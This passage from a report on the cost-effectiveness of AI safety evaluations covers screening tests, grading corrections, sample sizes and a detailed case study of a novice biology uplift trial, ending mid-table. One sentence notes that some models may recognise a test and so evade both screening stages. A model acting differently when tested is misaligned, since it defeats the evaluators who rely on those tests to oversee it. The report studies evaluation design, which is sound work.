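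Stopping runs early when they look hopeless carries the same risk. *EarlyEval* (2026) is designed to end an agent's run once more steps are unlikely to change the outcome. On an ordinary benchmark, this saves money with little downside. But on a long simulated attack such as The Last Ones, a rule trained on weaker models might stop the first attempt that would have succeeded.

All these methods aim to estimate an average or a ranking efficiently. To find rare failures, evaluators need to test dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, then correct for their overrepresentation. Suppose 5% of requests are high-risk, and the model fails on 1% of those but only 0.01% of the others. A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain about 1.8 failures on average, and would contain none 17% of the time. If evaluators use 2,000 of the 3,000 trials on high-risk requests, they can expect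 about 20 failures. To estimate the overall failure rate, they multiply each group's failure rate by its share of real requests and add the results.

The gain depends on knowing which requests are high-risk. Evaluators who test only the requests they consider high-risk learn nothing about failures elsewhere, so they have to spend some of the budget on ordinary requests. Li and colleagues' bound on unknown failures is useful for that part of the test because it covers kinds of failure nobody has listed, but it doesn't show evaluators where to look.

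### Screening before expensive tests

In staged testing, as in the British institute's pilot scheme, evaluators run a cheap screen on every model and give the full test only to those that trigger it. The expected cost per model is

cost of the screen + chance of a trigger × cost of the full test

and the chance of a trigger is

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

where p is the prior probability of danger and the other two figures describe the screen.

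Suppose the test in the release example costs $2 million, and a $50,000 screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. With a 2% prior, 16.5% of models trigger the full test, so the expected cost is $380,000 per model instead of $2 million.

However, some dangerous models pass the first test and never reach the full test. If the two tests miss models independently, together they catch only 72% of dangerous models (90% of 80%). Even a perfect full test couldn't raise this above 90%, because the first test catches only 90%. Using the figures from the release example, the lost sensitivity costs about $3.1 million per model. Fewer false alarms are worth about $2.1 million, since a safe model now has to fail both tests to be flagged. After adding the $1.6 million saved on testing, the developer is about $0.6 million better off.

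The result depends heavily on the share of dangerous models the screen catches. Staging breaks even at about 88%. At 80%, it would leave the developer about $2.5 million worse off than giving every model the full test. A looser trigger can therefore be worth the extra testing cost. A screen that caught 97% of dangerous models but flagged 40% of safe ones would more than double the testing bill, to about $870,000, but would leave the developer about $1.1 million better off than the original screen.

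These figures change if both tests miss the same models, for instance because those models recognise a test. The screen then causes fewer additional misses, since the full test would have missed those models anyway. Evaluators can estimate the number of additional misses by giving the full test to a random sample of models that passed the screen. Checking one in 20 would add about $84,000 per model in this example.

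Results from a screen with few tasks also depend partly on luck. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports three modified coding agents that led their first screens. On new tasks, two did slightly worse than the original agent, and the third gained 4.1 percentage points, which was not enough to pass the statistical test. The second stage should therefore use fresh tasks instead of adding to the results that triggered it. A model that falls just short of the trigger may have been unlucky, so it is worth testing again.

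Grading can also be done in stages, with the same weakness. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system in which one AI model answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. The system releases answers with consistently high scores without expert review and sends the rest to experts. Under one demanding rule, which required five high scores in a row, it released 769 of 1,000 answers, of which about 44 were wrong.

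### Correcting model grades with expert grades

Sending experts only the answers that a model is unsure about leaves its confident mistakes uncorrected. An alternative is to have the model grade everything and experts grade a random sample, then use the sample to correct the total. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected score = average model grade on all answers + average of (expert grade − model grade) on the sample

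Suppose a model answers 1,500 separate questions, and an automatic grader marks 40% of the answers correct. Experts then grade 150 of those answers, chosen at random. They reject 12 that the grader accepted and accept 3 that it rejected, a net difference of −9 out of 150, or −6 percentage points. The corrected score is 34%.

The corrected estimate is also more precise than one based on the 150 expert grades alone, with a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points instead of 3.9. Experts working without the grader would have to mark about 310 answers to match that precision. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) prices a human judgement at $5 and a model's at a cent or less. At those prices, the combined method costs about $765 and the experts alone about $1,550.

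The saving depends on how closely the grader tracks the experts. If model grades are plentiful and the correction is weighted in the best way, n expert grades are worth as much as

n ÷ (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of grades. In this example r is about 0.79, so each expert grade could count for at most 2.7. In the mental-health evaluation described earlier, trained reviewers agreed with specialists 78.8% of the time. An automatic grader with that record, on a test where half of the answers pass, would make each expert grade worth about 1.5, which would save a third of the experts' work.

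The method needs a random sample, so experts can't review only the answers the grader flagged. It is also designed to estimate averages, so it can miss rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 contains a working recipe for a toxin and the grader misses it, a sample of 150 will probably not include it.

### What a smaller margin costs

The number of grades that evaluators need depends above all on how small a difference they want to detect. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions is

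n = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) ÷ δ²

where δ is the difference to be detected, ω² is the variance between questions of the gap between the models' expected scores, and σ_A² and σ_B² are their within-question variances, with K_A and K_B answers per question. The two z values set how often the test may find a difference that isn't there or miss one that is. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, the first bracket is about 7.8 after squaring.

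Halving δ, the difference to be detected, quadruples the required sample because δ is squared. Miller calculates that detecting a gap of three percentage points takes 969 questions in a simple case without run-to-run noise, but the correct variance for that case gives about 727. The same rule applies to repeated runs of a whole agent benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting one point takes 36.

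Expert judgements follow the same pattern when evaluators want to show that an error rate is below a limit. In a simulation, Cho and Sun set the limit at 10% and counted the judgements needed for at least a 90% chance of approving a rule that would release 90% of an AI system's answers without review. When the true error rate was 5%, 600 judgements were enough, but when it was 9%, one percentage point below the limit, 16,300 were needed. At five minutes per judgement and $119 an hour, these would cost about $6,000 and $162,000 respectively.

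Cleverer methods can't always avoid the need for so many judgements. Cho and Sun prove that in the worst case, where the AI's own scores give no information about which answers are wrong, the number of judgements must grow with the inverse square of the margin, even if evaluators choose which answers to grade as they go. A good automatic grader can reduce the number, but the last percentage points before a limit will still require by far the most judgements.

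If the budget is too small, the method can fail to approve a rule that probably meets the error limit. In tests on the hardest real financial questions, the best rule had an observed error rate of about 1.5%. With 800 expert judgements, the method approved it in 22 of 30 trials when the limit was 10%, but in none when the limit was 5%.

If a model scores very close to the danger threshold in a small pilot, determining whether it has crossed the threshold could cost more than the answer is worth. The developer may do better to add safeguards as if it had.

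### Reusing other evaluators' results

Reusing published results costs almost nothing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* drew its conclusions from 30,859 existing rollouts, which would cost about $57,000 to reproduce at the agent leaderboard's average price. *Contain, Conform, Compare* releases the results from all 5,024 of its agent runs so that others can plan their tests and avoid paying for the same screens.

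To identify redundant tasks and measure how noisy each task is, evaluators need results for each task, not just an overall score. Ndzomga points out that most benchmarks publish only totals, and asks operators to release a plain file with one row for each combination of agent and task. Shared repositories such as Every Eval Ever are meant to collect results in a common format.

Researchers have also begun to predict the results of evaluations that haven't been run. *SimBA* (2025) picks a few representative datasets from a published table of scores and uses them to predict models' scores on the others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) makes similar predictions for whole benchmarks and estimates when they are reliable. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) makes predictions from stored answers, even if earlier models answered different questions.

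Such predictions assume that a new model resembles the old ones. Ndzomga found that large jumps in ability can quickly invalidate a set of tasks chosen from past results, and safety tests are most valuable after such jumps. Predictions are therefore better used to choose tests than to replace them. If a prediction puts a model far below the threshold for one danger and close to the threshold for another, the evaluator can spend more of the budget on the second. A test result far from the prediction is also a reason to investigate.

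Differences in method are a bigger obstacle to relying on another evaluator's results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports that rankings of complete systems (a model with a particular scaffold) are very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. But when the same models are ranked on the same tasks with two different scaffolds, the reliability ranges from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on the benchmark. Someone else's run with a weak scaffold or a small token budget therefore can't replace a new run with a stronger scaffold or a larger budget.

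In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, repeated runs of a model on an outside company's servers varied with a standard deviation of about 1.6 tasks out of 58. Chance alone could therefore produce a gap of up to about four tasks between two evaluators who did everything identically.

Secrecy is harder to overcome because publishing questions about weapons could spread dangerous knowledge, and future models might train on the answers. Evaluators can publish results with coded task names instead, but outsiders then can't judge what the tasks measured.

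An evaluator can often afford to check part of another evaluator's results. With access to the other's 500 tasks, it could rerun 50 chosen at random, for a tenth of the price of rerunning them all. If the two sets of runs disagree on 10 of the 50, the difference between the evaluators' overall scores is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise for a model near a threshold, but it would expose a broken scaffold or a token budget that was far too small.

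## A worked case: a laboratory trial compared with question sets

In early 2025, AI models began to outscore biology experts on question sets about laboratory work. Those scores did not show whether a beginner using the same models could do the work. Active Site, an American research nonprofit, tested this in the summer of 2025 with an uplift trial. The trial's cost, results and effect on expert opinion are all public, so it can be compared with the question sets that prompted it.

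### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones.

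Three core tasks represented the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Five of the 76 people with the internet alone (6.6%) completed the core tasks, compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). On the separate tasks, the AI group did better at cell culture (69% against 55%) and virus production (18% against 12%), and slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%), according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

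After the results were known, Hong and colleagues pooled these tasks with two others, pipetting and measuring RNA, in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

### What nine completions can rule out

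The trial rules out very large effects. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the true success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, both well above that range.

It is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

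These chances are the trial's sensitivity. In the earlier $2 billion case with a 4% prior, acting on a clean result did harm if sensitivity was below about 42%. By that standard, a decision-maker could rely on a clean result from this trial to rule out a tripling of the odds, but not a doubling.

With the planners' method and their 90% chance of detection, a trial would need about 440 people per group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 12%, nearly six times as many as took part. If costs rose in proportion, that trial would cost about $11 million. A cheaper option is to measure progress in smaller steps, since far more people get partway than finish. Hong and colleagues also did this, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. But the steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the early ones, and completing more steps doesn't mean someone can make a virus.

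The low completion rate was partly by design. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because otherwise there is no room for improvement. In their pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, three of five people finished without AI and four of five with it, after two attempts and some hints from an expert. They conclude that such studies should try to describe how AI helps rather than seek statistical significance. That is good advice for a ten-person pilot, which can show where people get stuck, but it is less useful to an official who needs to know how large the effect is in order to compare it with a danger threshold.

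The trial may also have underestimated the danger. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although a photograph of a cell culture is an obvious thing to ask about. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Some conditions also made the work easier than a real attack would be, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to join the tasks into one continuous process.

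### The price of a year's evidence

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, writes in a post for METR that it cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. He compares it with two question sets. The Virology Capabilities Test, on practical problems in virus laboratories, cost an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, on biology research more broadly, cost $2.9 million. He concludes that trials are less expensive than people assume. His comparison should be checked carefully because he helped run this trial and wants more of them.

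The LAB-Bench figure may be too high. It matches a two-year grant of $2,946,250, which Open Philanthropy's *FutureHouse Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* describes as support for benchmarks in general. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse* (2024) dates the award to March 2024, only four months before LAB-Bench appeared, so some of the money probably paid for other work. The trial's figure of $1.9 million may be too low, because it may leave out staff salaries. Four people working 2,000 hours each at $119 an hour, the rate TasteVal's experts earned, would add about $950,000 and bring the trial's cost close to the size of the whole grant.

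Righetti adds that question sets go out of date within months, which brings their yearly cost closer to that of the laboratory trial. The table shows each reported cost divided by three possible useful lifespans.

| Evidence | Useful for six months | Useful for one year | Useful for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.8 million a year | $0.4 million a year | $0.2 million a year |
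| Active Site trial | $3.8 million a year | $1.9 million a year | $0.95 million a year |
| LAB-Bench | $5.8 million a year | $2.9 million a year | $1.45 million a year |

How long an evaluation stays useful depends on its purpose. LAB-Bench was published in July 2024, and *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026) announced its successor about 19 months later. Over that period, LAB-Bench cost about $1.9 million a year, the same as a trial that stays useful for one year. But a question set meant to show that models know less than experts stops being useful when a model outscores them. The Virology Capabilities Test was never useful for that purpose, because OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists in the study that introduced it. It was still useful as a warning, and Active Site used it to choose the models for the trial.

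The trial also became outdated quickly. Four leading models came out while it was running, and Hong and colleagues published their paper six months after the last session. Righetti would like a new trial every six months, so by that schedule a replacement was already due when the paper was published. The result for people with only the internet should last longer, since it doesn't depend on any AI model. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how much a novice could do without AI.

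The table also leaves out marginal cost, which is much lower for a question set because each new trial needs new participants for eight weeks. Righetti notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are there. Testing several models together is therefore cheaper than testing them separately, but a model released the following month would still need a new trial.

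### Whether talent is scarcer than money

Righetti argues that a shortage of people who can run such trials, especially good organisers, holds them back more than a shortage of money. The team had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval, recruit 153 people and keep them coming for eight weeks. Few people have done all of this, and a larger grant would not have produced more of them in time. Bo and colleagues' survey of researchers weakly supports this argument.

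A trial costs about as much as LAB-Bench, but that shows only that both are expensive, not that skilled staff are harder to get than money. Most academic groups can't afford $1.9 million. The Frontier Model Forum (which AI companies set up), Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded this trial, and a team with such backers may well be limited more by a lack of skilled staff. But money is clearly the tighter limit for a researcher who has just lost a major grant, like one whom Bo and colleagues interviewed. Righetti also has a reason to stress the need for talent, because his post advertises jobs at Active Site, though he may still be right.

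If he is right, the trial also took time that the same four people might have spent on other work, such as running two smaller trials or designing one with experts instead of novices. Funders who want more trials would also have to pay to train organisers.

The trial's funding raises a separate worry, since AI companies had an interest in a reassuring result. Hong and colleagues report that funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The team also registered its main measure before the trial began and its statistical test before anyone saw which group had done better, which left little room to choose an analysis for the result it gave.

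### What forecasters learned

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, surveyed 77 people before the results came out: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of novices to succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. The superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%, but they also expected AI to double the success rate.

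The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. An outbreak counted if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again, and the median fell to 0.2%.

This is a small shift in a very uncertain number. A quarter of the original estimates were at or below 0.005%, and another quarter were at or above 1%. Only 26 of the 65 forecasters lowered their estimates, while 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The forecasters had also seen each other's answers by then, and no comparison group answered twice without learning the results, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

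Reading the table of results changed 65 people's beliefs about the risk, but it didn't make anyone less likely to start an outbreak. These figures therefore can't be used to value the trial as if it had reduced the risk. An actual fall of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a $1 trillion loss would be worth $1 billion, more than 500 times what the trial cost.

The sum also has a logical flaw. If it counts a result that lowers the estimate as a gain, it must count one that raises the estimate as a loss, and for a consistent forecaster the expected gains and losses cancel out. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.3% and will move either to 0.7% after an alarming result or to 0.2% after a reassuring one. To be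 consistent, this person must give the alarming result a 20% chance. The expected change is then 20% of a 0.4-point rise minus 80% of a 0.1-point fall, which is zero. The trial could still be worth a great deal, because the value of its information comes from what people do differently after each result.

### The break-even sum

A better calculation starts from an action. Suppose an alarming result would prompt AI developers to add safeguards, and that the safeguards would reduce expected losses by $1 billion. They would do so if they lowered the true chance of a $1 trillion outbreak by 0.1 percentage points, which is a quarter of the increase that forecasters would infer from the 25% result. With C for the cost of the trial, B for the expected loss avoided, S for the cost of the safeguards and a for the chance that the result is what prompts them, the trial pays for itself when the probability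 of an alarming result is above

C ÷ (a × (B − S))

If the safeguards are free, and developers always add them after an alarming result and never otherwise, this is $1.9 million divided by $1 billion, or 0.19%. If the safeguards cost $500 million, it is 0.38%. All the inputs except the $1.9 million are assumptions, and the table shows what happens when they change.

| Assumptions | Probability at which the trial pays |
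|---|---|
| Safeguards avoid $1 billion of loss and cost nothing | 0.19% |
| Safeguards avoid $1 billion and cost $500 million | 0.38% |
| The same, but the trial costs $2.9 million | 0.58% |
| Safeguards avoid only $600 million and cost $500 million | 1.9% |
| Safeguards avoid $1 billion and cost $500 million, but the result prompts them one time in ten | 3.8% |

A 50% rise in the price of the trial makes little difference. Whether anyone acts on the result matters far more.

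The formula's most generous assumption is that every alarming result is true. The trial's statistical test allowed up to a 5% chance of finding an effect where there was none. A false alarm would lead developers to spend $500 million for nothing, so a 5% chance of one has an expected cost of $25 million, about 13 times the price of the trial. When this cost is included, a trial with a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds is worth its price only if the prior probability of such an effect is above about 6.9%. For a doubling, which the trial would usually miss, the threshold is about 13%.

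Developers could avoid most of this cost by repeating the trial before spending $500 million. If they acted only after two alarming results in a row, the chance of a false alarm would fall to 0.25%, and the trial would be worth its cost if the prior probability of a tripling were at least about 1.2%. This assumes that errors in the two trials are independent and that waiting for the second trial does no harm. The latter assumption is doubtful, because the model would stay in use during the months the second trial took.

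Under these assumptions, the trial was a good purchase when its funders made it. The median forecaster had expected AI to raise success from 12% to 27%, which nearly triples the odds, and people with that expectation would have put the chance of a large effect far above 7%. The case for repeating the trial immediately is less clear. After learning the results, the median forecaster expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 trial, and 11% in 2030. But most of these forecasters had just been wrong about the first trial, and newer models may help more.

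Reassuring results can also save money if they lead developers to drop safeguards they don't need. But dropping safeguards based on this test would be risky, because it is likely to miss a moderate effect.

### The same novices' questions on a computer

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of questions and programming tasks, either with AI or with the internet alone. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and each alternated between the two conditions. The other 47 could program, and most did a single task under one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

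Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, though this figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them.

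A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. But the gap is less certain than the headline numbers make it look. Converting the odds ratio of 4.16 to a ratio of success rates, assuming a 5% success rate without AI, gives an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The tasks also differ in more than the need for manual skill. On one long virology problem, where Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key research paper, novices with AI did no better than novices without AI.

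The laboratory records suggest how an advantage on written questions can disappear in laboratory work. People with AI got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For DNA assembly, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't recognize the errors. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no quicker to submit correct ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

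Question sets measure what a model knows, quickly enough to inform a release. When models scored below experts, the results were often enough to rule out serious danger. Now that models score above experts, a high score could mean either a real threat or just that the model is good at exams. The computer-based study reduces this uncertainty by showing that novices can extract much of the knowledge, though on several sets the models scored higher alone than with a novice's help. Only the laboratory trial measures how much of the knowledge people can use to produce cells and viruses. If that share stays fairly stable, evaluators can use question sets for each new model and run an occasional trial to check it, as Righetti proposes.

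Neither study covers people who already have some training. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts will benefit from a better model before novices do, so a trial with novices gives its warning too late. It notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees. A reader replied that novices are far more numerous. If one person in a million would try to kill millions, America has about 300 such people, but only 0.2 among its 200,000 biology PhDs. Both can be right, because the reply is about who might attack and the essay is about when a warning would arrive. The essay proposes that each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without. This design would also need fewer people, because each expert serves as their own comparison.

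### Whether any decision changed

Righetti says that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of risk somewhat, which he considers helpful for decisions. He doesn't name a release, safeguard or policy that changed as a result. Such a change was unlikely, because companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to planning a release. He proposes running trials alongside releases and tightening safeguards later if a trial finds a problem. He accepts that this can't work for a model that its developer can't withdraw, such as one that anyone can download.

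Smaller studies are more clearly linked to decisions. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic ran its own trials of whether Claude models helped novices plan to acquire biological weapons, and that the results contributed to stricter safety measures for Claude Opus 4. They describe earlier uplift studies as very small, with 8 to 10 participants in some cases. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes Amazon's two-day exercise, which confirmed a material benefit from AI only for radiological attacks. According to the paper, the findings informed decisions about safeguards and deployment, but it doesn't specify which ones. In both cases the company that commissioned the test also controlled the model and had the result before release.

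A larger trial could gain some of the same influence at almost no cost. The forecasters recorded in advance how different results would change their estimates of risk. Developers could likewise commit in advance to the safeguards they would add if, say, 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks. In the break-even calculation, raising the chance that a result prompts action from one in ten to one in two lowers the required probability from 3.8% to 0.76%. Cutting the price of the trial by four-fifths would have the same effect.

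## How often costs are reported and compared with benefits

Evaluators can account for the cost of a test in three ways. They can report the resources they used, such as tokens, expert hours or dollars. They can report the cost alongside the result, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does. Or they can compare the cost with the value of the decision the test improved. The release example is a comparison of this kind with invented numbers, and Zhang and Esposito's break-even analysis is a partial one for a real programme.

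Token counts help another team plan its budget, and costs listed beside scores help it choose between tests, but neither shows whether a test was worth running. The evidence on how often evaluators report costs or compare them with benefits covers only what they publish, and a developer that publishes no costs may still have weighed them in private.

### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two reports that gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same software benchmark. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite, partly because the reports had used different scaffolds. This led them to write *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, which examines how much twelve well-known benchmark papers disclose about how their evaluations were run. Eight introduced tests for agents,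 and four introduced older tests that ask for a single answer.

Each paper received a score on five fields, with 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. Its overall score is the average of the fields that apply to it.

| Field | Average of eight agent papers | Average of four older papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and test environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
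| Model and its settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

To get full marks for cost, a paper only had to give token counts, a dollar cost at a stated price, or the time taken. Even so, all eight agent papers scored zero. Among the twelve, only the paper that introduced MBPP, a set of programming problems, got full marks.

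Some of these scores are questionable. MBPP got its marks for reporting the computing power and carbon emissions of training, which are not costs of evaluation. The paper on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, also reports the computing power used to train a model, but it scored zero because it left out the cost of running the test. By that standard, the MBPP paper's training figures should not have counted either.

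The zeros for the agent papers are also less certain than they look. The AgentBench paper reports roughly 4,000 and 13,000 model calls. Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered giving it half a mark, which one of their written rules seems to allow, but gave it zero. They couldn't open the full text of the OSWorld and MLE-bench papers in the format they were using, so they relied on the abstracts and online instructions. Hugging Face broke down the cost of MLE-bench into processor time and tokens, so the full MLE-bench paper may well contain figures that the audit missed.

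Eight papers would be too few to estimate the disclosure rate precisely, even if every score were right. If they were a random sample, finding no disclosure in any of them would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 31%. If the MLE-bench paper does report its costs, that limit would rise to about 47%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead chose papers that introduced famous benchmarks, rather than later papers that used them, and did not select them for relevance to safety. One person did all the scoring in a single pass.

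They call the audit a pilot and say a representative one would need 50 to 100 papers and a second auditor. That would not be expensive, because they designed the scoring to take about an hour per paper. Two people scoring 100 papers each would need about 200 hours in total, which would cost $23,800 at the rate TasteVal's experts earned. If none of the 100 papers disclosed its costs, the upper limit on the true disclosure rate would fall to about 3%.

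Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspect that papers leave out costs because agent tests are expensive and reporting the cost makes the results look worse, but they acknowledge that this is speculation. They found omissions but no false statements about costs. They also describe a related problem in which researchers test a model on only part of a benchmark, usually to save money, without saying so. Readers then don't know what the test cost or how the budget limited it.

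### Two large collections of results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public repository of evaluation results from papers, leaderboards and test logs, converted into a common format. By May 2026, it held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues write that cost "remains underreported and difficult to infer", but they don't count how many of the results include a cost.

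About 2% of the repository's runs come from four leaderboards that report costs along with scores: ARC Prize, the Berkeley function-calling leaderboard, CocoaBench and Exgentic. The share of all runs with a published cost could be higher because some other leaderboards publish costs too. Also, about 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and some of those papers may mention costs that the repository doesn't record.

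When a source reports costs, readers can use them to choose between setups. On CocoaBench, for instance, two scaffolds using the same model both scored 45.1%, but one cost $111 to test and the other $166.

A missing cost is hard to infer because the reader needs both the number of tokens and their price. The price depends on which company or machine ran the model, and the repository lacks this information for about 98% of runs. The common format has an optional field for the tokens used on each question, but a run's record has no main field for its total cost. Batzner and colleagues say future work should make costs easier to derive.

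They instead estimate what it would cost to repeat everything in the collection:

cost = evaluations × (tokens read × price per token read + tokens written × price per token written)

They count 230,000 evaluations and assume that each has 1,000 questions, with 100 tokens to read and 20 to write per question. Their middle estimate uses prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and adds 60% for an AI grader. This comes to $0.96 per evaluation, or about $221,000 in total. The total falls to about $4,100 with a very cheap model and no grader, and rises to about $368,000 with a more expensive model and a grader.

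Batzner and colleagues call this estimate conservative because it leaves out the extra cost of agent tasks, long reasoning, repeated runs, failed attempts and human grading. Those costs could be large. If 1% of the evaluations used a reasoning model that wrote 2,000 tokens per answer instead of 20, the middle estimate would rise by about $68,000, even without extra grading. However, some other assumptions may make the estimate too high. It uses the same commercial price for every model, although many in the collection may be small and cheap, and it includes an AI grader for every test, although ordinary software can mark many of them. Removing the grader alone would lower the middle estimate to $138,000.

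The estimate is also not a record of actual spending. It would equal the money saved by sharing results only if someone would otherwise have repeated every test. If researchers would have repeated a tenth of the tests, sharing would save about $22,000 on the middle estimate.

*Evaluation Cards* reviews what experts think evaluators should disclose. It collected 730 recommendations from 52 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and sorted each by its main theme. Only 23, or 3%, fell under a theme that combined cost with ease of use and practical operation. In a separate classification by purpose, 78% aimed at transparency or accountability and 5% at efficiency or limiting resource use.

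Evaluators, engineers and policy specialists expressed similar priorities in interviews. Their recurring concerns were whether someone else could repeat a test, whether its documentation was complete, who had reported the result, and whether scores were comparable; cost was not among them. This may help explain why evaluators seldom publish costs, since they have little reason to collect figures that readers don't request.

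The checklist that came out of the review does include costs. It asks evaluators to:

- state the computing power, number of samples and other resources needed to run the test;
- explain how they measured costs in tokens, dollars and time, and what they left out;
- describe how options such as more repeats or stronger elicitation would change the cost, speed and strength of the evidence;
- explain any difference between the resources they planned to use and those they actually used.

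To answer the third item, an evaluator has to relate extra spending to better evidence, not just list resources. If the answer included numbers, readers could compare the cost-effectiveness of different versions of a test.

*Evaluation Cards* also reports how much information is missing from about 102,000 published results, but its main figures are not about cost. Of the results it checked, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for, but that figure averages over 28 fields, so it can't show how often evaluators report costs.

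One of the missing settings, the maximum length of a model's answer, does affect cost estimates. It was absent from 95.6% of results. A reader could calculate the most that the model's answers could have cost from that limit, the number of questions and the price per token, but usually can't do so without the limit.

These figures don't independently confirm the findings of Batzner and colleagues, because *Evaluation Cards* takes its test results from their repository. Both projects also rely on public results, so neither can show how carefully a government institute or developer tracks the cost of confidential tests, which may include some of the most important safety evaluations.

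### What a full account would include

Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a way to report computing costs with almost no extra work. They wrote about 30 lines of extra code for each of two widely available agent programs. At the end of a run, this code saves a file listing the tokens read and written, the number of tool calls, the time taken and the dollar cost. Leaderboard operators could ask for these files along with the scores and show readers which information is missing.

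The files leave out expert time, which was by far the larger expense in the mental-health evaluation discussed earlier. A run that crashes before the software writes its file may also leave no record of its cost.

That evaluation is a better model for a full account because it lists the cost of each kind of human work separately and discloses that one reviewer's scores were unusable. Kapoor and colleagues also reported the runs they had to discard. Details like these help other evaluators budget for work they will have to throw away.

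The invented account below puts such costs next to the original plan, with expert time at $119 an hour.

| Expense | Planned | Actual |
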